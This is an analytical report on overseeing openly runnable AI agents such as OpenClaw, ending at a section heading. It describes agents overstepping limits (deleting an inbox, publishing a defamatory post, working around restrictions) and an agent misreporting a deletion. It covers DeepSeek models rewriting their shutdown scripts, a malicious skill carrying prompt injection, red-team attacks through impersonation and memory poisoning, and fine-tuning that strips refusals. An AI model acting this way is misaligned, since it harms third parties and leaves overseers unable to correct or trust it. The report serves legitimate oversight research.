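# Enforcing oversight over general-purpose AI agents that anyone can run

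## What is an openly accessible AI agent, and what would it mean to oversee one?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next, an agent asked to get a refund can search old emails for the order number, fill in the form on the shop's website, and write again a week later if no money has arrived. Several companies run such agents on their own servers, where company staff can monitor the agents and switch them off. Since late 2025, however, anyone with a computer has been able to download a free program that turns a language model into an agent. It is much less clear who could oversee an agent running on a stranger's laptop, or how.

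The idea goes back at least to Auto-GPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023 that called OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop and tended to get stuck. OpenClaw brought such agents to a wide public. It is a good running example because its developers document it in detail and a great many people use it.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. In its introductory post two months later, he wrote that it had started as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". He gave up a later name, Clawd, at the request of lawyers for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and then replaced the next name, Moltbot, because he had tired of it. When he published the post, the project had over 100,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. On 17 April 2026 it had 359,370 stars and 73,120 forks,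 which are copies of the code under other users' accounts.

The program runs on its owner's machine and acts without waiting for a prompt. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, observed that the program is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, files, browser and chat apps. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the code as long as the copyright notice stays with it. The licence also disclaims all liability on the authors' part.

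In February 2026 Steinberger announced on his site, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised continued support. The foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff, and OpenAI is among its major donors. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. In its launch statement, the foundation counted 4.5 million new "claws" a week, but it didn't explain how it counts them or how many stay in use, so the figure is best read as a sign of scale. The statement's slogan, "Your agent, your machine, your rules", fairly summarises an arrangement in which the foundation maintains the code and the people who download it run the agents.

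OpenClaw 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) called it the largest update in the agent's history, and much of the work made installation easier for beginners. By then OpenClaw was one of many such agents. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* described what it does as ubiquitous, and if that is right, a rule that named only OpenClaw would leave most of the problem unaddressed.

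### One task, step by step

OpenClaw's blog post announcing version 2.0 suggests a modest first task for a new user to give the agent. A parent asks it to watch an inbox for emails from the children's school and send a Telegram message when something important arrives, such as a notice that homework is due.

An agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model reads and produces text but cannot open a mailbox by itself. The harness is the software around the model that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and permissions. OpenClaw is a harness with no model of its own, so the parent has to connect one. The parent is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent (the nearest term in the European Union's AI Act is "deployer"). A provider is whoever develops a model or system and makes it available under their own name.

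The core of the harness is the gateway, a process that runs all the time. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, it sits between the messaging apps, the tools and an outside model. By default, the gateway has the agent go through a task list every 30 minutes, so the parent gives the instruction once and the agent then keeps checking the inbox without anyone prompting it.

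When a check starts, the harness assembles a prompt. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the official description of a run, lists its contents: the program's standing instructions, a list of available skills, background files from the operator's workspace, and any settings for that run. The harness sends the prompt to the model. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model then writes either a reply or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a particular tool with particular parameters. Here the tool call would be to fetch new mail. The harness checks that the request has the right form, runs the tool, and passes the result back to the model as more text. If one of the new emails asks for a signed form by Friday, the model next requests to send a Telegram message, and the harness sends it. The run ends when the model makes no more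 requests, and the harness saves a transcript.

Everything the agent does in the world therefore passes through the harness as an explicit request, which a program can record or refuse. But the school's email and the parent's instruction both reach the model as text. A stranger could email orders that the model might follow as if they came from the operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

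A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. In OpenClaw, it is a folder containing a file of written instructions. The parent might download one for reading the school's awkward web portal from ClawHub, the public registry. OpenClaw's *Skills*, a documentation page from before version 2.0, tells operators to treat such downloads as untrusted code and read them first. One reason is that, according to the same page, the harness puts the name and description of each active skill into the model's prompt, so a stranger's words are among the standing instructions before anyone has used the skill. Another is that a download normally goes into the folder that takes precedence over the others, so it overrides a built-in skill of the same name.

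The agent's memory consists of text files on the operator's machine, one for preferences, one for lasting facts, and one for each day's notes. If the parent says that cake sales do not count as important, the harness can save that to a file and load it into later sessions. Nothing else carries over between sessions, and the operator can open and edit the files.

Permissions determine which tools the model may request, which accounts and folders those tools can reach, and which requests need the operator's approval. They matter even for the school emails. Krebs on Security quotes the programmer Simon Willison's warning that an attacker can easily steal data through any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The inbox supplies the first two. Permissions determine whether the agent also has the third, and a Telegram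 tool that can message only the parent gives an attacker much less opportunity than one that can message anyone.

The second example in the release post needs wider permissions. The operator's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the operator bought for their father, and the operator tells the agent to find the answer and send it to him. The agent searches years of receipts and writes to the brother from the operator's account. The brother never agreed to deal with an agent and may not know he is dealing with one.

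### Three ways to run the same agent

OpenClaw works with many models, and the operator's choice of model affects oversight more than any other choice they make. "Open" means different things for software and for models. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and redistribute. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone who downloads them can run the model and alter it. Developers often publish the weights without the training data or the code that produced them, and sometimes under a licence with conditions. A programmer can look through OpenClaw's code for the line that sends a message, but nobody can look through a model's billions of weights in the same way to find out how it will behave. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet without holding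 the weights.

In the simplest setup, an operator connects the open harness to a hosted model. The version 2.0 installer looks for the user's existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions. The "OpenClaw (running Opus 4.6)" that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog was such an agent, since Opus is one of Anthropic's hosted models. At every step, the harness sends the provider the whole assembled prompt, including the text of the emails. The provider can filter or refuse requests, or close the account.

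An operator can also use an open-weight model on rented servers. OpenClaw's *Local models*, written before version 2.0, mentions the Chinese model families MiniMax, Kimi and GLM, which operators can reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different hosts. Some of these hosted models are tied to a region, so an operator can, for example, keep traffic in the United States. The developers present this as a privacy feature, but it also lets the operator choose the jurisdiction. An operator whom one host turns away can look for another with the same weights. A more skilled operator can rent a bare machine and load the weights onto it, in which case the hosting company may see little more than that the machine is busy.

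The operator can also run an open-weight model at home. For comfortable use, the developers recommend at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or an equivalent set of graphics cards, at about $30,000. They consider a single card with 24 gigabytes of memory good enough only for lighter work. *Install a local-first AI agent*, from NVIDIA, which sells the cards, suggests models for cards with 12 to 16 gigabytes, the sort found in gaming computers. The two pages are compatible, because a small model will run on cheap hardware but will be slower, less able and easier to fool. With a local model, no outside company sees the requests, and according to the documentation, local models "skip provider-side filters".

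| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented servers | Open-weight model on the operator's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the weights | The provider | The host, and anyone who downloads them | The operator, and anyone who downloads them |
| Which outsider can read the requests | The provider | The host, or possibly nobody if the operator rents a bare machine | Nobody |
| Who can cut off the model | The provider | The host, until the operator moves | Only the operator |
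| What it costs to begin | A subscription or a fee per use | A fee per use or per hour | A gaming computer at the least, about $30,000 for comfort |

The harness is the same program wherever the model runs, and it can run on a laptop or a rented server. OpenClaw's settings also let an operator list fallback models, such as a local model to use when a hosted Claude model is unavailable. The developers intend this for breakdowns, such as a home server going offline, but it would presumably also leave an operator who lost the hosted account with a working, if weaker, agent.

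### Four powers

"Oversight" is a loose term that we can split into four powers, which different people may hold: to know what an agent does, to set limits on it, to stop it, and to hold someone responsible for what it has done.

Operators of OpenClaw can know almost everything about what their agents do. Transcripts and memory files are on their own disks, and the gateway keeps an audit ledger that records the start, end and result of each run and tool call, but not the content. Outsiders know far less. A model provider or host sees only the requests that reach it. The school's mail system receives an ordinary login, and the brother sees a message from a relative. When OpenClaw connects to a custom model server, it omits the labels that would otherwise identify it to the company running the server.

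The parent can set limits in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to write "never delete anything" in the chat or in a memory file, which the model will read and probably follow. OpenClaw's guide to memory says that memory can preserve the context of an approval "but it does not enforce policy". The other is to attach a hook, a small program that inspects each tool call before it runs. If the hook returns "block", the tool does not run, whatever text the model produced, and no lower-priority hook can reverse the decision. Enforcing a written rule requires either a mechanism that prevents breaches or someone who will find out about them and has the means to act.

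In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The power to stop an agent therefore depends partly on reaching it in time. In OpenClaw, a cancellation by the user ends the whole run, including any fallback models. If the user doesn't cancel, each attempt with a given model can run for up to 48 hours by default. Every fallback gets a new 48 hours, and the operator can remove the limit altogether.

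An injured party can hold someone responsible only if they can find a person behind the agent and some law or contract makes that person answer for it. The software provides neither a way to find that person nor a duty to answer. The MIT licence protects its authors, and the foundation's slogan leaves the rules to the operator, but neither binds a third party such as the brother, who has signed nothing.

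An operator who wants the first three powers has them, because hooks, ledgers, approvals and time limits are all settings on the operator's own machine. These settings help a careful parent control an agent that goes wrong, but they do nothing against someone who runs an agent to defraud pensioners, since that person can delete the hook and has no wish to press stop. Where the model runs strongly affects which of the four powers anyone other than the operator can hold.

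### Why the usual methods fit badly

Much product regulation starts from a product's purpose, but a general-purpose agent has no fixed one. A regulator can check whether a pacemaker keeps a heart in rhythm and forbid its sale if it does not. An agent's tools can fetch a school email and send a reminder, or read a victim's email and send a threat, depending on the instruction the operator types after installation. The software also changes often. Before version 2.0, the developers put out 106 releases in 230 days, most within a day or two of the last, so a certificate for one version would have been out of date within the week. Skills change what an agent can do even without a new release.

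Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, either. A car maker can write to registered owners, and the provider of a hosted model can withdraw it for every customer in an afternoon. The OpenClaw Foundation can publish a safer version and urge people to install it, but it cannot make them, and the MIT licence lets anyone keep using, altering and sharing the old one. Most of the 73,120 forks are probably idle, but one would be enough to keep the code in circulation if the foundation closed. Published weights cannot be recalled either, and a developer also cannot repair a fault in copies that other people already hold.

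A copy of an agent on someone's laptop still depends on outside companies. It needs a model, which in two of the three arrangements runs on servers supplied by a company. It also needs an account on a messaging platform to send messages, and a bank or payment firm to spend money. Companies that an agent depends on in this way are intermediaries. A website or bank that has to decide whether to deal with an agent is a relying party. Neither can recall the program, but both can refuse to serve an agent if they can tell it is one and have some reason to object.

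## What deception and misuse have these agents been involved in?

An agent may deceive or harm someone because its operator wants it to, because it goes beyond what its operator asked, or because an outsider has taken control of it. Each cause needs a different remedy. An operator whose agent overstepped usually wants to prevent a repeat, so approvals and limits on the operator's own machine can help. An operator mostly needs ordinary computer security to prevent hijacking, such as checking who is giving the orders and vetting add-ons before installing them. Neither remedy stops an operator who means to defraud people, so somebody else has to step in. Real cases don't always fit neatly into one of these categories, partly because an operator in trouble has a reason to blame the software.

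### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The best-documented case of 2026 began in February, when a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make Matplotlib faster. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, maintained by volunteers and downloaded about 130 million times a month. The change addressed an issue that the maintainers had labelled as a good first task. Willison concluded that the account belonged to an OpenClaw agent, partly from the row of crustacean emoji on its profile. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands it takes responsibility for it, and Shambaugh had written up this task to give beginners practice.

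The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent went through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information, and claimed that he had rejected the code out of insecurity and prejudice. The post included some invented details. The agent later posted an apology and kept proposing changes to other projects.

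The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator said the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator described telling it to set up scheduled jobs for finding projects, writing code and proposing changes, then giving it little guidance. A typical message was "Respond how you want." The operator denied requesting the post or reading it before it appeared. The operator also published the agent's personality file, a page of plain English instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down and to champion free speech. The file contained none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards.

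All of this depends on the word of an unidentified person. Shambaugh believes it, while 404 Media wrote more cautiously of an "alleged" agent. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh argued that it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack, because a person who did so now has a cheap and untraceable way to order thousands more. That seems right for victims, but the answer matters more when choosing a remedy. A setting that required approval before the agent published anything would probably have prevented the post if the operator's account is true, but would have done nothing if the operator ordered it. In either case, the operator chose to leave the agent running for six days afterwards.

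Shambaugh also estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than his. This is one person's impression of those who chose to comment, so although the post persuaded some readers, we can't infer how many it would persuade in general. The news site Ars Technica added to the false record by covering the affair with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that an AI tool had made them up.

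A milder case began with a loose instruction. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, the agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners on their owners' behalf, and began screening candidates. Luo had not expected this and said the profile did not show who he was. The agent arguably did as it was told, since a dating site is a platform, but no sensible human assistant would have read the request that way. By contrast, Summer Yue's agent began deleting her inbox despite a clear order to confirm before acting.

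Agents run by major AI companies have overstepped, as well as those run by careless hobbyists. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's own agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Both companies hold their models' weights and employ people to watch for such behavior, so having a responsible company in charge evidently does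 not guarantee control, though it did mean that someone could investigate and then change the arrangements.

### Agents that outsiders could take over

Skills give attackers an easy way to reach an agent, because the operator installs them voluntarily. Chang, Narajala and Habler, who work on AI security at Cisco, tested a skill for OpenClaw called "What Would Elon Do?". The skill instructed the agent to send data to a server belonging to the skill's author without notifying the operator. It also contained a prompt injection meant to make the model ignore its safety guidelines and proceed without asking. The researchers' scanning tool flagged nine problems, two of them critical. Someone had also artificially pushed the skill to first place in the registry's rankings, which could mislead operators who take popularity as a sign of safety.

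Cisco sells security products and used the post to announce the scanner, so its verdict that OpenClaw "fails decisively" may deserve less weight. The finding about the skill does not depend on that verdict, because the skill itself contained the command to send data out.

It is harder to tell how common such skills are. TechTrenches' *AI Agent Platforms*, a newsletter article, reports two audits by security firms. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub, or about 12%. Snyk examined 3,984 skills and confirmed malicious content in 76, or about 2%. The firms presumably looked at different times and defined "malicious" differently. Snyk also found at least one security flaw in 36% of skills, but that figure includes mistakes an author can make without meaning any harm, such as carelessly storing passwords. None of these figures measures how many operators installed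 a malicious skill or what they lost.

Operators can be exposed through no fault of their own, as happened on Moltbook. Its founder said that AI had written all the site's code. On 31 January 2026 the security company Wiz reported to the site's maintainer that anyone could use a key visible in its public code to access the entire database. A stranger could have taken over any agent's account on the site. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents among the exposed data. Some of the conversations contained passwords for other services.

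Wiz's researchers could also change the database, and they rewrote an existing post to prove it. An attacker could have used the same access to plant hidden instructions that thousands of visiting agents would then have read, but no such mass hijacking is known to have happened. The maintainers closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted them, and SiliconANGLE reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data before then. A few days later, Fortune (2026) quoted Willison describing Moltbook as his current pick for "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster".

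### The *Agents of Chaos* study

News stories report what went wrong but not what was tried. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with an experiment in which people were invited to attack AI agents. The team set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, with long-term memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model. The agents had no restrictions on their tools and could edit their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes making innocent requests and sometimes trying hard to break them. The team counted at least ten significant security breaches.

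Several of the successful attacks needed no technical skill. One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent checked the permanent user ID behind the name and refused to cooperate in the channel where the two had already been talking. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. The agent accepted the name there, deleted its own memory and configuration files on request, and reassigned administrative access.

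Agents also disclosed private information in a similar way. An outsider who said the request was urgent got one agent to share a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the outsider. Another agent's refusal depended on how the request was worded. It refused to give out the Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the email itself, it shared the whole text, including the Social Security number and a bank account number.

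The most elaborate attack exploited an agent's memory. An outsider proposed that the agent co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server, and the agent saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on a web page that the outsider could edit, and the outsider later added "holidays" on which agents were supposed to behave in particular ways. After a reminder to check for that day's holiday, the agent tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. The outsider also added a list of banned members, and the agent removed people from the server when the outsider asked it to enforce the list. It also passed the link to another agent without being prompted. After one successful deception, the outsider could keep changing the agent's instructions by editing the web page, although the agent still needed a message before it acted on them.

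Agents also misreported their own work. A researcher asked one of them to delete an email that contained a secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own local mail setup, then reported that the secret was gone. The owner later found the email still in the mailbox on the mail provider's website. Whether or not the agent intended to deceive, an operator who relies on an agent's summary of what it did may be relying on something false.

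Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, but they did not estimate how often. Several people tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them found the private-channel method. An agent refused more than fourteen variations on a trick that used fake system commands, and instructions hidden in images or encoded text also failed. We can't use the results to rank the two models because the researchers did not give both the same tests, though agents running on each obeyed strangers. The models date from early 2026, and few careful operators would give an agent such free use of a machine, though many careless ones might.

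The agents hardly ever used OpenClaw's scheduling functions to pursue goals by themselves, and they kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software was part of the reason, but the pattern continued after an update. This counts against the more dramatic fears about such agents. It is also consistent with the matplotlib case, where MJ Rathbun's operator had explicitly told the agent to set up its scheduled jobs.

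### Operators who meant harm

MoltMatch also had a case of probable misuse by a person. AFP found that the site's third most popular profile, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no agent and did not use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought that a human had probably connected an agent to a fake X account that used her pictures, because the site allows agents only to swipe, match, message and tip. If so, the agent did not steal the pictures, but OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database with an AI-generated summary, attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw, alongside cases like Luo's. Counting incidents from entries like this one would overestimate how often agents misbehave by themselves and underestimate how often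 people misuse them.

The main evidence on organised crime and espionage comes from the AI companies' own threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products detected the group's malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until it went undetected. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. In another, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

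Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the security company ESET discovered. The program sends a description of the victim's screen to one of Google's hosted Gemini models, which returns the next tap or swipe. So an agent can also run on a phone without the owner's consent.

Most of the fraud in OpenAI's reports involves people using a chatbot to do familiar work faster. *Scam operations* (2025) covers groups that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that such groups were fitting AI into their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to deceive young men in Indonesia. Its members typed some prompts into ChatGPT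 by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot, a combination that OpenAI called unusual. None of these cases involves an agent that finds a victim, wins their trust over several weeks and collects the money with no human involved.

It is easy to create enough accounts for a swarm, a large group of AI-run accounts that act together to look like public opinion. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, and a simple program could have registered millions more. The site had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI, so posts on Moltbook are poor evidence of what agents do when left to themselves. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* describes an influence operation that used a single ChatGPT account to write a batch of comments, which six different accounts then posted on X. These examples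 don't show whether swarms change people's minds. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that influence campaigns had gained no breakthrough capabilities from using Google's models.

The threat reports also don't show how much difference AI made to the crimes. Anthropic defines "uplift" as how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. That is the right thing to measure, but investigations of real crimes have no comparison group. The credential theft took 34 hours, but we can only guess how long a skilled team would have needed without agents, or whether these criminals could have done it without them.

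### Open or hosted?

If most misuse ran through hosted models, the companies that provide them could in principle stop most of it. The recorded cases seem at first to suggest that it does run through them.

| Case | Likely fault | Harness | Model | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post attacking Shambaugh | Agent, with a negligent operator | OpenClaw | Several, from different providers | The victim |
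| Luo's dating profile | Agent, on a loose instruction | OpenClaw | Not reported | AFP |
| Chong's photographs | Operator | Not reported | Not reported | AFP |
| Espionage in Ukraine and Europe | Operator | Claude Code and custom tools | Claude (hosted) | Anthropic |
| Romance scam from Cambodia | Operator | Not reported | ChatGPT (hosted), at least in part | OpenAI |
| PROMPTSPY | Operator | Purpose-built | Gemini (hosted) | ESET, then Google |
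| Planned mass break-in | Operator | Not reported | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Google |

Where investigators of fraud or intrusion could name the model, it was nearly always a hosted one, probably in part because criminals prefer hosted models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers working hard to get anonymous access to the better ones, for example by automating account registration and abusing free trials. The ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks. The underground service Xanthorox is advertised as having its own independent model, but Google found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. People would hardly go to this trouble if a free download served them equally well, so hosted models must have had some advantage for them, at least until the spring of 2026.

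The rest of the pattern arises because a provider can search the requests that reach its servers, but nobody logs what a criminal does with downloaded weights on a private machine. In the last row of the table, the model was not identified. Google found that criminals planning a mass break-in had a program to bypass a login check, and its style strongly suggested that an AI model had helped write it. Its explanatory comments read like a textbook, and one gave an invented severity score. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, and it named no other. A fraudulent email written by an open-weight model would offer even fewer clues to its origin.

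Companies can miss even hosted use when an operator spreads it across several models or providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. MJ Rathbun's operator rotated between providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes the cases it selects as the most notable and novel, not the typical ones. For these reasons, nobody can use the reports to calculate what percentage of misuse involves open rather than hosted models.

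Harnesses leave more traces than open-weight models do. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experimenting with OpenClaw alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which suggests they were rehearsing. It also saw a suspected Chinese group use the agent tools Hexstrike and Strix against a Japanese technology firm. Anthropic observed that anyone can now download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that reproduce much of what a suspected state-sponsored group built for itself in 2025. When such a harness calls a hosted model, the provider can still close the account, but that may be only a temporary obstacle. PROMPTSPY's makers planned for it by building in a way to replace the program's Gemini keys remotely.

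We therefore have good evidence that criminals misuse hosted models and some evidence that they use downloadable harnesses. There are almost no recorded cases of misuse of open-weight models on private hardware, but the record would look much the same whether such misuse was rare or common. Stricter controls on hosted models would also give criminals more reason to switch to open-weight ones. The only safeguards left would then be those built into the model, which anyone holding the weights can try to remove.

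## Do a model's built-in safeguards survive once anyone can download it?

Someone who downloads a model gets only the safeguards built into its weights. The main one is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as one for a copy of a bank's login page. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Other safeguards run only on the provider's servers: filters that check each request and answer, monitoring for patterns of misuse, and the power to close an account.

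Some developers publish filter programs alongside the weights. These help operators who want them, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone else can trivially disable them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, has accepted that its server-side filters are not included in a download. Its new release policy requires testing its models without those filters, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

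### Why further training removes refusals

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and it picks up whatever the text contains, including French grammar and how common scams work. In safety fine-tuning, which comes later and is much shorter, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or rewards it for answers that raters prefer. Each round adjusts the weights slightly, until a refusal becomes the most likely response to a harmful request.

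Fine-tuning leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports the argument that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability without removing it. Anyone who has the weights can weaken the refusals by fine-tuning the model again on different examples, which takes far less work than teaching it the capability from scratch. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make this difficult.

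Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. A small firm that trains a model on its own customer letters might end up with an assistant that refuses fewer harmful requests than the one it downloaded, and would have no reason to check. A criminal may not need to train anything. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

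Many operators presumably do neither and run the weights as published. Even the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, used none of the usual tricks for bypassing safeguards. So it still matters how an unmodified model behaves without its provider's filters.

### Tests of a DeepSeek model

DeepSeek released a model called V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August 2026 and paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test it. The results came out in late November as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The report covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026): 16 of what the model can do, 13 of how it tends to behave and 7 of how well it resists attack. The two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI may still have had some reason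 to be lenient if it hoped for more commissions, but the findings are not especially flattering.

ChinaTechNews reported that the model attempted to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without provider-side guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI gives the same figures but says the model actually rewrote the scripts. It also describes the figures as shares of "relevant cases", which may not mean all runs.

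Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, published a similar-looking figure in October for a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI took no money from DeepSeek and used the company's public interface.

| Tester | DeepSeek model | Condition | How often the model interfered with its shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
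| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | Without guardrails | 40% of relevant cases |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | With guardrails | 12% of relevant cases |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | After a warning that shutdown was imminent | 39% of tests |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | With an explicit instruction to allow shutdown | 2% of tests |

Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. This might have made them behave better than usual or play along with what looked like a dramatic scenario, so the 40% figure does not predict how an agent on someone's laptop would behave. The differences between conditions are probably more reliable than the rates themselves. In Fangcun AI's test, one sentence of instruction made a very large difference, and an honest operator can include that sentence. An agent can rewrite a shutdown script only if its permissions on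 the machine allow it to edit the script.

The attack tests matter more for misuse. Concordia AI used adaptive jailbreaks, prompts that an attacker keeps revising until the model complies, and the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but an operator who runs the weights at home has no guardrails unless they install them. Stan (2026) also reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

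The capability results were more reassuring. V4 Pro 0813 was behind the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five risk areas tested, and it could not carry out a complete attack on a live computer system by itself. But Concordia AI tested the model only by sending prompts through DeepSeek's interface. It did not retrain the weights, as a determined person with a downloaded copy could, so its results probably understate what such a person could get the model to do.

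### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One approach is to simulate, during training, someone fine-tuning the model towards harmful answers. The developer measures how well the simulated attack works and adjusts the weights so that the next one works less well. A method called TAR works roughly like this. Another method, circuit breaking, targets the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It trains the model to scramble the activations that a harmful request would normally produce, so that it gives no coherent answer.

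Such defences tend to do well in their designers' own tests. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack them, the best hold for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. One likely reason is that the designers train against a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them hardened against misuse, to the same nine kinds of tampering, searching for the settings that did the most damage. They then scored the models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies but can no longer give coherent answers is of little use to a criminal.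 Under the most damaging attack that met this condition, every model scored above 0.74.

TAR did a little better than the rest, lowering the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But even before any attack, the model with TAR answered only about 18% of the general questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from answers that were simply wrong. Few people would choose to download a model that had lost so much accuracy for a small gain in protection.

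Most of the models in the study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Early tests on two undefended models of 32 and 70 billion parameters found them just as easy to alter. The defences looked better against a deliberately weakened attack. With careful tuning, one called Booster kept a model's score down to 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model. This might stop a casual tinkerer, but I doubt that matters much with open weights, since only one person with more skill needs to remove the safeguards and publish the result.

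### Leaving the knowledge out

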